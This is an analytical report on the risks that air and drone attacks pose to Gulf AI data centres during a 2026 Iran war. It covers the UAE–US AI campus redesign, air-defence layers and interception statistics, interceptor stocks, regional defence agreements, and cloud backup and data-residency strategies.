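Converting an old bunker might save time and money. The cheapest facility Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, which is less than a new building above ground costs. But old bunkers are usually small, and few are likely to have hundreds of megawatts of power nearby.

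Removing heat from a buried hall is harder than making the hall strong enough. Lefdal uses cold fjord water, which the Gulf doesn't have, so the chillers there would stay outside. Generators also need openings for air and exhaust. Losing this equipment would stop the buried chips without damaging them. Going underground therefore protects the investment better than it protects the service, unless the owner also builds spare cooling and power.

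### The UAE–US AI Campus

The UAE now faces these choices partway through construction. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the country, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced plans for a 5 GW campus on a single site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) in Abu Dhabi. Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the Emirati president's website, says nuclear, solar and gas power would supply it.

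Khazna is building the $30 billion first phase, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. In October 2025, G42 expected 200 MW to be ready in 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

Construction continued during the war. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) still gave the end of the year as the expected opening date for the first phase.

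On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan, citing six unnamed sources who included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. According to the version in The Straits Times, Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours. Four of the sources said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Two people said the first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and that the rest would probably be spread over several locations.

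Officials were considering putting some data centres underground. The most sensitive data, such as that used by the military, might go inside mountains. Other likely changes included blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and air defences. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. The headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) makes the decision sound more final than that, and could also suggest that the $30 billion first phase is being broken up, although Reuters reported that this part would stay.

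The AI campus project has changed, and Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the planners of Dubai's new main airport are also considering building parts of it underground.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment. G42's reply doesn't contradict the Reuters report, since work on the first phase could proceed as planned while the government redesigned the rest.

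The reported redesign would leave a fifth of the planned capacity at the site Iran threatened by name, near an air base Iran has already attacked. Dispersing the other 4 GW would reduce the damage from any one strike, but every site in the UAE would still be within Iran's range.

The mountain halls would be better protected but have less warning of an attack. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, and those in Ras Al Khaimah are only about 100 km from Iran, less than half as far as Abu Dhabi. A drone would arrive in a little over half an hour. Thick rock is probably worth the lost warning time for the servers, which can't be moved to shelter anyway, but less so for the cooling plant outside. Moving military data into separate halls would also remove one legal argument for attacking the civilian sites, as long as no other military work remained there.

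Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that, with the first 200 MW built, Khazna announced in December 2026 that it was mobilising for the next phase of the project. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, according to Nagraj, so it already has experience building at smaller sites. The announcement does not settle where the remaining 4 GW will go.

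## Air defence and what security partners provide

Strong roofs and wide spacing limit the damage after a weapon arrives. Active defence means detecting the weapon and stopping it before it arrives, with interceptors, guns or jamming. A developer can decide how strongly to build, but it relies on the host state for nearly all active defence. The Gulf states in turn rely on foreign suppliers, above all the United States.

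### How the layers work

Iran attacks the Gulf with three main kinds of weapon. A ballistic missile climbs very high and then falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. A cruise missile is in effect a small, pilotless jet aircraft that flies low. A Shahed-type attack drone also flies low, but slowly, and is cheap enough for Iran to send dozens at once. No single system works well against all three, so defenders use several in layers.

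Defenders need warning before they can fire. American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within seconds, and the United States shares these alerts with partners. Drones give off too little heat for this to work well. Defenders can look for them with radars near the coast, aircraft flying above them, or networks of cameras and microphones.

| Layer | Works best against | Main weakness |
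|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptors | Ballistic missiles, while still very high | Useless against drones; very few interceptors |
| Patriot and M-SAM II interceptors | Ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, aircraft, cruise missiles | Too scarce and expensive for cheap drones |
| Short-range missiles such as Iron Dome | Drones, rockets, some cruise missiles | Cover a limited area and can run out in a large raid |
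| Guns and lasers | Drones within a few kilometres | Little time to fire; dust and haze weaken lasers |
| Jamming | Drones that steer by satellite or radio | Some drones carry backup guidance |

The UAE owns the American THAAD and Patriot systems and the South Korean M-SAM II (Binnie, 2026, *Ballistic missile attacks on UAE remain steady*). Israel helped it expand its short-range defences during the Iran war. RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* (2026) describes Iron Dome, a surveillance system called Spectro and a laser called Iron Beam. Britain sent its Rapid Sentry short-range system to Kuwait in March (Janes, 2026).

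Jamming protects a large campus less well than it protects most targets. It drowns out the satellite signals or radio link that a drone steers by, but the drone keeps flying and comes down somewhere else. If it lands 300 metres from its aim point on a site several kilometres across, it may hit another building. Many data centres set their clocks by navigation satellites, so jamming can also disturb the campus, and the operator should have backup clocks.

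Layered air defence is powerful because each layer stops some of the drones that the previous one missed. If one layer stops 80% of drones and the next stops 75% of those that remain, only 5% get past both. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons, since two layers that rely on the same radar will both fail if it breaks.

### What the Gulf states report

The UAE has published the fullest figures. According to defence ministry totals reported by the Emirati radio station Hit 96.7, the country had detected 262 ballistic missiles by 10 March and destroyed 241 of them. Another 19 fell into the sea and two came down on land. The UAE had also detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 1,385. The other 90, or 6%, fell inside the country.

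By this count, drones were a much greater threat to a data centre in the UAE than ballistic missiles were. The defenders stopped all but two of the missiles that would otherwise have reached land. About 45 times as many drones got through, and one drone is enough to disable a cloud data centre building.

The ministry's later totals do not give a leakage rate, because what they count has changed.

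| Total up to (2026) | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones | Ministry's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 186 | 8 | 812 | Detected |
| 10 March | 262 | 8 | 1,475 | Detected |
| 11 March | 268 | 15 | 1,514 | Intercepted |
| 31 March | 433 | 19 | 1,977 | Engaged |
| 6 April | 519 | 26 | 2,210 | Engaged |

The 3 March figures come from Binnie's *UAE reports more than 1,000 Iranian attacks* (2026), the 31 March figures from Janes, and the 11 March figures from Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept six ballistic missiles, seven cruise missiles, 39 drones* (2026). Each 11 March figure equals the number detected by the day before plus the number intercepted that day. The "intercepted" total therefore includes 21 missiles and 90 drones that, a day earlier, the ministry had said it did not intercept. Dividing the "intercepted" figure by the "detected" one gives a false success rate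 of about 100%. By 6 April, Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026) was using the word "engaged", which means only that the defenders tried to intercept the weapons.

Even the better figures are incomplete. The ministry did not say what the 90 drones hit or how many fell in empty desert, and it did not count damage from the debris of successful interceptions. Al Jundi's *UAE’s air defences successfully intercept 9 ballistic missiles, 6 cruise missiles*, from the first days of the war, reports that the defenders destroyed all eight cruise missiles but that doing so still caused some collateral damage.

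Interception rates also varied from day to day. On 10 March the UAE detected 35 drones and stopped 26, so about a quarter got through, compared with 6% over the whole period. This is a small sample, and the defenders may have let some drones through because they weren't heading for anything valuable. But the average may not apply on the day a data centre is attacked.

Other Gulf states have published less. Janes reports that on 1 April Qatar said it had stopped two of three cruise missiles and that the third had hit an oil tanker. Bahrain's military said it destroyed "several" Iranian aerial attacks on 14 November but gave no number (Emirates 24|7, *Bahrain intercepts and destroys several Iranian aerial attacks*, 2026). Saudi Arabia stopped 252 of 278 Houthi attacks over five months, or 91%, according to Harding's *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (2026). That figure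 comes from an intelligence assessment passed to Harding's newspaper, not from the Saudi government.

Soliman counts 2,201 Iranian ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones over the whole war up to 6 May, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something. He concludes from these success rates of 93% and 95% that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". The rates are impressive for national air defence, but they don't support his conclusion, because a country can stop most attacks and still lose important data centres. When drones disabled two of AWS's three UAE zones, only a few dozen had got through in the whole country.

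### Why 95% may not be enough

Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones at one campus, and the defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. On average, one drone per attack reaches the campus.

The table gives the chance of at least one drone getting through for other cases.

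| Chance of stopping each drone | 5 drones | 20 drones | 50 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through below 5%, the defenders would have to stop each one with a probability of more than 99.7%. At the UAE's interception rate up to 10 March, the chance is about 72%.

A drone that gets through may hit a car park or an empty hall and do no serious damage. This is one reason to combine air defence with hardening. If walls and spacing mean that half the drones that arrive do little harm, the defenders can miss twice as many for the same damage.

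The calculation also assumes that interceptions are independent, which is not true in a large attack. A radar can track only so many targets, and a launcher holds a fixed number of interceptors and takes time to reload, so drones that arrive together can overload both. If a battery can fire at only 15 of 20 drones before they arrive, at least five get through however accurate it is. A failed radar, a dust storm or a new kind of guidance also affects every interception at once. If one drone gets through a gap in the coverage, the attacker can send others along the same route.

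Linked failures can make it less likely that any drone gets through. Suppose a defence stops 99% of drones in nine attacks out of ten, but only 59% in the tenth, when something goes wrong. On average it stops 95%. In an attack by 20 drones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 26%, compared with 64% if the defence had an independent 95% chance of stopping each drone. But the chance that five or more get through rises from 0.3% to almost 10%, and when something does go wrong, an average of eight get through.

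This may be worse for the owner, because spare cooling groups and a second substation can keep a campus running after one hit but not after eight. An owner who has planned for single hits should ask how the defence would perform on its worst day rather than rely on its average performance.

### Interceptor stocks and costs

An air defence that works at first can fail weeks later if it runs out of interceptors. Freddy Khoueiry of the risk company RANE, quoted in The New Arab, says "the real constraint" for Israel and the Gulf states is the size of their interceptor stocks, because factories make the missiles slowly.

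The think tank CSIS found in May that the United States had fired more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the Iran war and taken delivery of only 172 in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). CSIS expected stocks to recover in 2029 if the war did not resume. At 172 a year, replacing 1,000 would take almost six years, so recovery in 2029 would require much faster production.

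The war with Iran resumed, and by late July the United States had used nearly two-thirds of its Patriot interceptors. It had about 800 left, along with about 250 THAAD interceptors, according to a later CSIS analysis cited by Korte (2026). Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, writes that these two systems have no good alternative against ballistic missiles because the navy's ships are generally too far away. He warns that shortages may force the United States and its partners to take more risks when choosing what to intercept. The United States also needs these interceptors for its plans for a war with China, and Ukraine has asked for some too.

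The Gulf states keep their own interceptor stocks secret. The website Crosscheck relays estimates by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America that Bahrain had fired up to 87% of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait about 75% each, and Qatar about 40%. These second-hand figures date from earlier in the war and exclude later deliveries. If they are roughly right, a new full-scale attack would meet a weaker defence than the one that failed to stop the strikes on AWS.

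Firing an interceptor at a much cheaper drone can be worthwhile when it protects an expensive data centre. Scroll.in puts a Patriot interceptor at $4 million, and Fox News puts a THAAD interceptor at about $15.5 million, while common estimates for a Shahed drone are in the tens of thousands of dollars. Firing a Patriot at each of 20 drones would cost $80 million, perhaps a hundred times what the attacker spent. In the earlier example of a $10 billion campus, a single hit cost the owner $2.5 billion, so spending $80 million to prevent one would still be worthwhile.

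Defenders would run out of Patriot missiles long before firing them became too expensive to justify. Scroll.in gives an estimate of 80,000 Shahed drones in Iran's stock, about 100 for every Patriot in the American stock in July. The drone total is uncertain, and Iran could not launch them all. Still, no plausible supply of Patriots could stop a threat of that size, so a site in the Gulf needs guns, lasers and cheap short-range missiles against drones.

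### Who operates the weapons, who decides and who pays

A developer can't buy a Patriot battery, because the United States sells such systems to governments and controls who may receive them. Short-range weapons are easier to obtain, but firing them is normally left to soldiers or police. In the United States, for example, a drone legally counts as an aircraft, and a company that shoots one down can face criminal charges. American law also forbids private jamming. No Gulf government appears to have published rules that allow a data-centre company to run its own interceptors, so a developer should assume it needs written permission.

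The law of armed conflict gives the operator another reason to leave armed air defence to the state. Employees who fire at an enemy state's drones risk losing their protection as civilians. An air-defence weapon is also a military objective, so it should stand far enough outside the fence that a strike on it would not damage the chillers. The operator can still take unarmed measures, such as installing cameras and acoustic sensors, putting nets or screens over outdoor equipment, and connecting its control room to the national warning system.

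Military planners usually decide what to defend first by ranking sites by their importance, their vulnerability and the likelihood of an attack, then assigning the available batteries from the top of the list. In *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, Marks asks whether Gulf governments include data centres in this planning or treat them as commercial property. He wants data centres to get the same dedicated protection as energy and water plants. There is no public answer for the Gulf's existing sites, although the UAE is reportedly considering air defences for its AI campus.

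Marks makes a good case for defending the largest campuses, but a government short of interceptors may reasonably disagree. In summer, losing desalinated water would harm people in Abu Dhabi much sooner than losing a chatbot would. A campus that runs hospital records or payments would rank higher for protection than one that mainly serves customers abroad.

Soliman writes that data-centre clusters could have dedicated air-defence batteries or rely on the national system. He argues that the national approach could cost more because a whole country is harder to defend than a few sites. But the UAE will defend its cities and bases whether or not it has data centres, so the relevant cost is only what protecting the data centres adds. THAAD and Patriot cover wide areas and are too scarce to reserve for one company, so defence against missiles has to be national. Guns and short-range missiles protect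 only what is near them, so a site that needs them against drones must have its own.

RUSI's March analysis of the strikes leaves open whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the companies that own them should owe in return. So far the state has paid for the national system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the UAE bought more than $33.8 billion of American military equipment and services, including missile defences, through official sales between 1950 and 2023. The owner of a single site gets most of the benefit from weapons placed there and could reasonably pay for them. In the $10 billion example, local defences that halved the chance of a hit would be worth up to $25 million a year to the owner in peace and $250 million in war.

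### What the partnership agreements commit states to

Gulf governments can offer a developer the protection of their own forces and whatever forces their partners send. Their formal agreements with these partners vary a lot, and several are weaker than the announcements suggested. The table includes NATO's Article 5, the best-known mutual defence clause, for comparison.

| Agreement | What the partners undertake | Does it bind? | Could it cover a commercial data centre? |
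|---|---|---|---|
| US–Bahrain, 2023 | Consultation, then any response they agree on | Yes, but no court can enforce it | An attack on one would lead to talks |
| US–UAE Major Defense Partner status, 2024 | Cooperation | Not as a promise of defence | No sign of it |
| US order on Qatar, September 2025 | A response, military "if necessary" | Binds US agencies until a president revokes it | Yes, as territory or critical infrastructure |
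| US–Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Cooperation, as far as officials have described it | Unknown, since the text is secret | Unknown |
| NATO Article 5, 1949 | Mutual defence | Yes, by treaty | Yes, as an attack on a member's territory |

**Bahrain.** The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026) is the full text of the 2023 agreement, which Britain joined in June 2025. If someone attacks or threatens one party, all of them must "immediately meet at the most senior levels" to work out what defences it needs. They then carry out whatever economic, military or political response they agree on. The clause has been nicknamed "Article 4.5", as Dent of the Washington Institute mentions, because it stops just short of NATO's Article 5.

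*The United States and Bahrain Sign Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2024) records that the White House called the agreement binding. Officials also said it was not a treaty and so needed no ratification, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. The parties must settle disputes by talking, and all commitments depend on available funds. Once the agreement has been in force for five years, any party can leave with six months' notice. A drone strike on an AWS building in Bahrain is an attack on Bahraini territory, so it falls within the clause covering such attacks. The technology articles deal with secure networks and supply chains and do not give data centres any special protection from air attack.

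**The UAE.** The United States has not publicly promised to defend the UAE, the site of the Gulf's largest planned campus. President Biden named the country a Major Defense Partner in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024). RUSI's *Defence and Connectivity* finds that the statement offers training, exercises and military collaboration "without providing further details". A letter of intent in May 2025 added a plan for a "structured road map" towards closer cooperation, according to The National's *UAE Defence Ministry signs military partnership with US* (2025). An older defence cooperation agreement took effect in 2019. Shephard Media reported at the time that the two governments described its purpose as closer coordination.

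**Qatar.** President Trump signed the executive order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* on 29 September 2025, weeks after Israel attacked Hamas targets in Doha. The order says the United States will treat any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. It requires the United States to respond with all "lawful and appropriate" measures, and American officials to maintain joint plans with Qatar for responding quickly.

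The Qatar order is the only one of the four American arrangements that mentions critical infrastructure. It doesn't define the term, and a foreign-owned campus serving foreign customers might not qualify, but an attack on the campus would still be an attack on Qatari territory. The bigger weakness is legal, because nobody can enforce the order in court and it depends on available funds. A data centre should also last longer than a presidency, and CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, which calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country, points out that the next president can easily reverse it.

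**Saudi Arabia.** The US and Saudi governments did not release the text of their Strategic Defense Agreement, according to the Middle East Institute. A White House statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) said the agreement would help American defence companies operate in the kingdom and bring Saudi money to offset American costs. The Council on Foreign Relations says the agreement also gives US forces more access. Trump also made Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, a status that brings military and economic privileges but no security commitment. The agreement falls short of the treaty the Saudis had wanted, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*. A developer can't rely on an unpublished text, though the Saudi government could share more with the developer in confidence.

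Even Article 5 of the NATO treaty leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. It is stronger than the Gulf agreements because the members ratified it as a treaty and have spent decades building a joint command and a shared air-defence network around it. Those arrangements make quick help likely, and most of them don't depend on the article's wording.

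### New agreements since the war began

The most important new agreement is the Makkah Joint Defence Agreement, which does not include the United States. Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Pakistan signed it on 7 August 2026 and agreed to treat an armed attack on any of them as an attack on all, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, Turkiye and Pakistan sign Makkah joint defense agreement* (2026). The governments at first published only a joint statement, and in August PISM, a Polish research institute, could not establish whether they would set up NATO-style institutions (*The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement*).

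The text of the Makkah defence pact between Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan emerged in October (Porter, 2026). The pact commits the three countries to mutual military assistance and to cooperation on intelligence, logistics and arms production (Business Standard, 2026). An attack on a data centre in Saudi Arabia would presumably count as an attack on the kingdom. Pakistan's foreign minister says the pact is open to other countries and replaces no existing agreement (PBS, 2026). The UAE has not joined.

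Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence agreement with each other in Riyadh on 30 November. *Trump rules out Iran deal; Saudi Arabia, Qatar deepen defence ties* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agreement to enhance cooperation, a much weaker commitment than mutual defence. The Gulf states' technology pacts with Washington are separate from these defence agreements and provide no air defence.

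### How the partners performed in 2026

The war tested these promises only in part. The United States was already fighting Iran when Iranian weapons hit the Gulf, so it remains unknown whether it would have gone to war to defend Bahrain or Qatar. The war did show how much help arrived and how fast.

Bahrain used its consultation clause, Article II, on 5 March, when its national security adviser held talks with the American regional commander and the head of Britain's armed forces, according to the adviser's own website, nasser.bh (2026). CENTCOM's *Bahrain, UK, U.S. Hold Virtual C-SIPA Defence Working Group Meeting* (2026) describes an online discussion of Iran's attacks and the importance of working together. By then the war was in its sixth day, and a drone had damaged AWS's Bahrain site. Officials had no doubt been in touch before, and the partners met the agreement's literal terms reasonably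 well, but the cloud region still came under further attack.

Resupply was slow. In the first week of the war, a Gulf official said that "all of us in the Gulf don't have enough" interceptors (The Irish Times, *How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict*, 2026). Officials said the United States had committed to supply more but had not yet delivered. Every Gulf state and Israel needed the same missiles at the same time. This was another common-cause failure, because several countries relied on the same stock and one war left them all short.

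The UAE had no public American promise of defence, but Israel, with which it had signed a peace treaty in 2020, helped defend it. Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026) reported that Israel sent an Iron Dome system and troops to operate it. Israel was itself under heavy fire at the time. This case suggests that the wording of an agreement is a poor guide to who will help. Shared enemies, troops already in place and spare capacity seem to matter more.

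Opinions of the American performance changed as the war went on. In its first days, Defense One's *The US built up its missile defenses* (2026) praised American, Israeli and Gulf forces for performing exceptionally well, and credited their performance to more than two decades of joint investment. By June, Gulf confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken", according to the Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts in Nakhoul's *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026). Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio toured the region to reassure its leaders, who doubted the proposed peace deal (L'Orient Today, 2026). Both judgements can be right, because a government can still feel exposed when its defences stop more than 90% of incoming weapons.

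The United States kept intercepting missiles after the ceasefire broke down. In late July it shot down several that Iran had fired in what the US military called an "attempted surprise attack" (Dunlop, 2026, *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns*). The UAE's own defences intercepted missiles and drones again on 12 July (Pavithran, 2026, *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*).

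The Makkah pact has had less visible effect. Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia continued after the three countries signed it, and debris from a Houthi missile wounded four people in Riyadh in the week to 5 December, according to the *Iran–Gulf weekly brief* (2026) from Vigil Consilium, a small research site. The brief also reports that Pakistani troops left for Saudi Arabia at the end of November. Pakistan's army did not say how many went, what they would do or whether it sent them because of the pact.

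### Whether partnership makes a site safer

Supporters of these partnerships can point to defences that no company could buy. The UAE had engaged 519 ballistic missiles by 6 April. Firing one $4 million Patriot interceptor at each would cost more than $2 billion, and defenders often fire two, which would double the cost. These figures exclude radars, crews and the satellites that gave warning. A data centre within the covered area gets a share of this protection for free.

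Critics argue that the partnerships help create the danger. The Times of Israel's *Iran war fallout puts UAE on tightrope between Jerusalem and Tehran* (2026) includes the view that ties to Israel made the UAE "a major target". The News says that the United States and Israel triggered a war the UAE had long tried to avoid, and that closer cooperation with Israel could antagonise Iran further. American bases and technology companies give Iran a reason to fire at the host country.

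Iran also attacked Kuwait and Qatar, which have no formal relations with Israel, so ties to Israel can't be the whole explanation. Both host American forces, but every Arab state in the Gulf has some military relationship with the United States, so there is no neutral neighbour to compare them with. The UAE is also close to Iran and has many valuable targets.

Partnership may raise the chance of conflict, but it lowers the chance that a weapon gets through if conflict comes. The expected-loss formula can account for both effects. In a hypothetical case, a site without a partner faces a 5% annual chance of conflict and a 60% chance of being hit during it, which gives a 3% annual chance of a hit. With a partner, the chance of conflict doubles to 10%, but the chance of being hit during it falls to 20%, which gives a 2% annual chance of a hit. Partnership is worth having in this case, but it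 would not be if it more than tripled the chance of conflict.

A developer rarely has a choice about nearby military bases. Those in Abu Dhabi are already there, and they put a campus in danger whether or not the army defends it. A developer who accepts the site should therefore start asking for as much of the bases' protection as possible before it signs the lease.

### Questions for the host government

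Much of this information is secret, and a ministry may answer only in confidence or decline to answer. A refusal is still useful, because the developer can then plan as if the answer were no.

1. **Is the site on the armed forces' list of places to defend?** The ministry may not reveal the exact ranking, but it can confirm in writing whether the campus ranks with power and water plants or with office buildings.

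2. **Which systems cover the site against ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones?** Ask about each weapon separately. A Patriot battery 20 km away may be good protection against a missile and almost none against 20 low-flying drones.

3. **How many drones arriving together can the local defences engage, and how long do they take to reload?** If the answer is 15, the developer should plan for what happens when 20 come.

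4. **How many drones and pieces of debris have landed within 10 km of the site since February 2026?** This is better evidence than a national interception rate, and the government almost certainly has it.

5. **Do the same defences cover the power station, gas pipeline and cable landing that the site depends on?** If not, protecting the campus may only move the attack.

6. **Who will crew the short-range weapons, and where will they stand?** The developer should want state personnel and a position outside the fence.

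7. **Who pays for the weapons, and who replaces the interceptors after the first raid?** An agreement that covers only the purchase leaves out what could be the larger bill in a long war.

8. **What has a foreign partner promised to supply, and by what date?** A signed delivery schedule is worth more than a statement of friendship. Ask also which other countries are waiting for the same missiles.

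9. **How will a warning reach the control room?** The operator may have only minutes to act, and it needs to know in advance who can order staff into shelters.

10. **Will the government tell the operator if it moves the defences away?** A battery that protects the campus today may be more urgently needed at an air base next month.

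## Keeping data and service when a site is lost

An air-defence battery can miss, run out of interceptors or move to another base. If a drone then hits the data centre, the damage to customers depends on what data and computing capacity they have elsewhere. Copies of data are cheap to store outside the attacker's range, but spare capacity to run a service costs much more, and AI chips may be hard to find at short notice.

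### How zones keep copies

Within a cloud region, a provider can replicate data synchronously, storing each change in two or more availability zones before confirming to the customer that it is saved. This works only over short distances because each confirmation has to wait for a signal to reach the other zone and return. A round trip through fibre takes about a millisecond between sites 100 km apart, but at least 50 milliseconds between sites 5,000 km apart. Copies on other continents therefore usually lag a little behind the original, and a sudden loss of the original destroys any changes not yet copied.

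Providers also try to stop one fault from reaching several zones. *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) states that AWS zones do not share generators or cooling equipment and draw power from separate substations. AWS also updates each zone's software at a different time, so that a faulty update does not reach every zone at once.

Spreading a service across several zones works well against ordinary faults. On 11 November 2026 a fault in one zone of AWS's Tokyo region stopped many customers from starting new servers there. AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026) records that most existing servers in the zone kept running, that customers could start new ones in the other two zones, and that engineers fixed the problem in under six hours.

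The virtual disk attached to a rented server is stored in a single zone unless the customer copies it to another, so a company can use a three-zone region and still have only one copy of its records.

### Why the usual sum fails in a war

Engineers justify spare copies by multiplying the probabilities of failure. AWS's customer guide *Reliability* gives the example of two components that each work 99.9% of the time. Their combined availability is 99.9999%, because both fail together only 0.1% of 0.1% of the time. The guide specifies that the components must be independent.

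Suppose a region has three zones, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing two or more in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is once in about 3,400 years.

The same 1% could instead come from a 5% chance of war, in which each zone has a 20% chance of being lost. The chance of losing two or more zones during a war is then 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Multiplying by the 5% chance of war gives about 0.5% a year, or once in about 190 years.

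| Chance in a year | Independent losses | Losses caused by war |
|---|---|---|
| A given zone is lost | 1% | 1% |
| Two or more of the three are lost | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| All three are lost | 0.0001% | 0.04% |

The chance of losing any given zone is the same in both cases, but losing two zones is 17 times more likely in the second, and losing all three is 400 times more likely. Both figures would be higher if the hits were linked, as they probably would be.

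The same arithmetic shows where to put another copy. Suppose the customer's data survives the loss of one zone but not two, and the customer adds a copy in a second three-zone region that the same war would reach, such as Bahrain. The chance of losing the data in both places is 5% × 10.4% × 10.4%, or about 0.05% a year. If the extra copy instead goes to one ordinary building somewhere distant, such as Europe, with an unrelated 1% chance of loss, the chance of losing both is about 0.005%, roughly a tenth as high.

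### How much data and time to lose

A customer needs to set two limits before choosing a backup. The recovery point objective is how much recent work it can accept losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long it can accept being out of service. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* compares four arrangements that use a second region, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

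| Arrangement | Kept in the second region | Data lost | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Stored copies | Hours, or about five minutes with continuous backup | Up to 24 hours |
| Pilot light | A live copy of the data, with most servers not yet running | Minutes | Tens of minutes |
| Warm standby | A small running duplicate | Seconds | Minutes |
| Active-active | The full service, already handling customers | Almost none | Possibly none |

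These targets apply to one customer on an ordinary day. After a strike, thousands of customers look for servers at once, as they did in the UAE's remaining zones in March. AWS suggests reserving capacity in advance, which makes the cheaper arrangements more expensive.

AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* suggests that stored backups may be enough if one data centre is lost, but that customers worried about losing a whole region should consider the other three arrangements. That advice is too demanding for a small company that could survive two days offline. Stored copies in Europe would have saved nearly all the data that AWS later found it could not restore. A bank might reasonably run payments in two regions at once but keep ten-year-old statements only as stored backups.

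Customers with a live duplicate still need dated backups, because the duplicate copies mistakes and deletions along with good data. An intruder who wipes the original, as hackers wiped Kyivstar's servers, may wipe the duplicate seconds later. Customers also need to check when their backups expire, because many systems delete old backups automatically and could delete the last good copy during a long outage. MongoDB let its UAE customers postpone the deletion dates.

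### What the contract leaves to the customer

AWS's standard agreement makes customers responsible for backing up their data. The version dated 1 June 2026 excludes liability for the value of a customer's content and for lost profits, and excuses failures caused by war (AWS, 2026). It also caps AWS's total liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses records that would cost $5 million to recreate should therefore expect almost nothing from AWS, though local law may override some of these limits.

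The agreement also bars AWS from moving content out of the regions a customer has chosen unless the law requires it. Customers generally want this restriction because it stops a provider from moving their records to a country they distrust. But it means they can't count on AWS to move their data to safety when a war starts.

Some of the companies at risk have no contract with AWS but buy software from a supplier that runs on it. MongoDB is one such supplier, and it had to tell customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain. A company should ask each important supplier which region holds its data and where the backups are.

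### When the law forbids the safest copy

Data-residency laws require certain records to stay in the country. Governments pass them so that their own courts and police can reach the data and foreign governments can't. In an exposed region, such a law can keep every copy within range of the same missiles.

AWS's recovery guide says a plan with several regions will not suit a customer that must by law keep its data in a place with only one AWS region. It adds that using several zones within a region gives good protection "against most disasters". The UAE has one AWS region, and two of its three zones failed within a day.

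The UAE's 2019 law on health data bars organisations from storing or sending it abroad unless a ministerial exception applies. The central bank's 2021 outsourcing rules require banks to keep their master records in the country. They do not prohibit a second copy abroad, though a bank may need permission to send customers' data there. Both the law and the banking rules predate the war, so a customer should ask its regulator whether any wartime exception applies. In its March updates, AWS told customers to pick a new region that met their data residency requirements, but left them to work out which regions qualified.

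A customer that can't get permission can still use a second provider elsewhere in the country, or keep disconnected drives in a vault far from any likely target. A regulator might also accept an encrypted copy abroad if the keys stay in the country. In that case the customer needs several copies of the keys, because losing them would make the backup useless.

### Ukraine's transfer in 2022

Ukrainian law required certain government and private records to stay on servers inside the country until parliament allowed them to move to the cloud a week before the Russian invasion, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine’s data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022).

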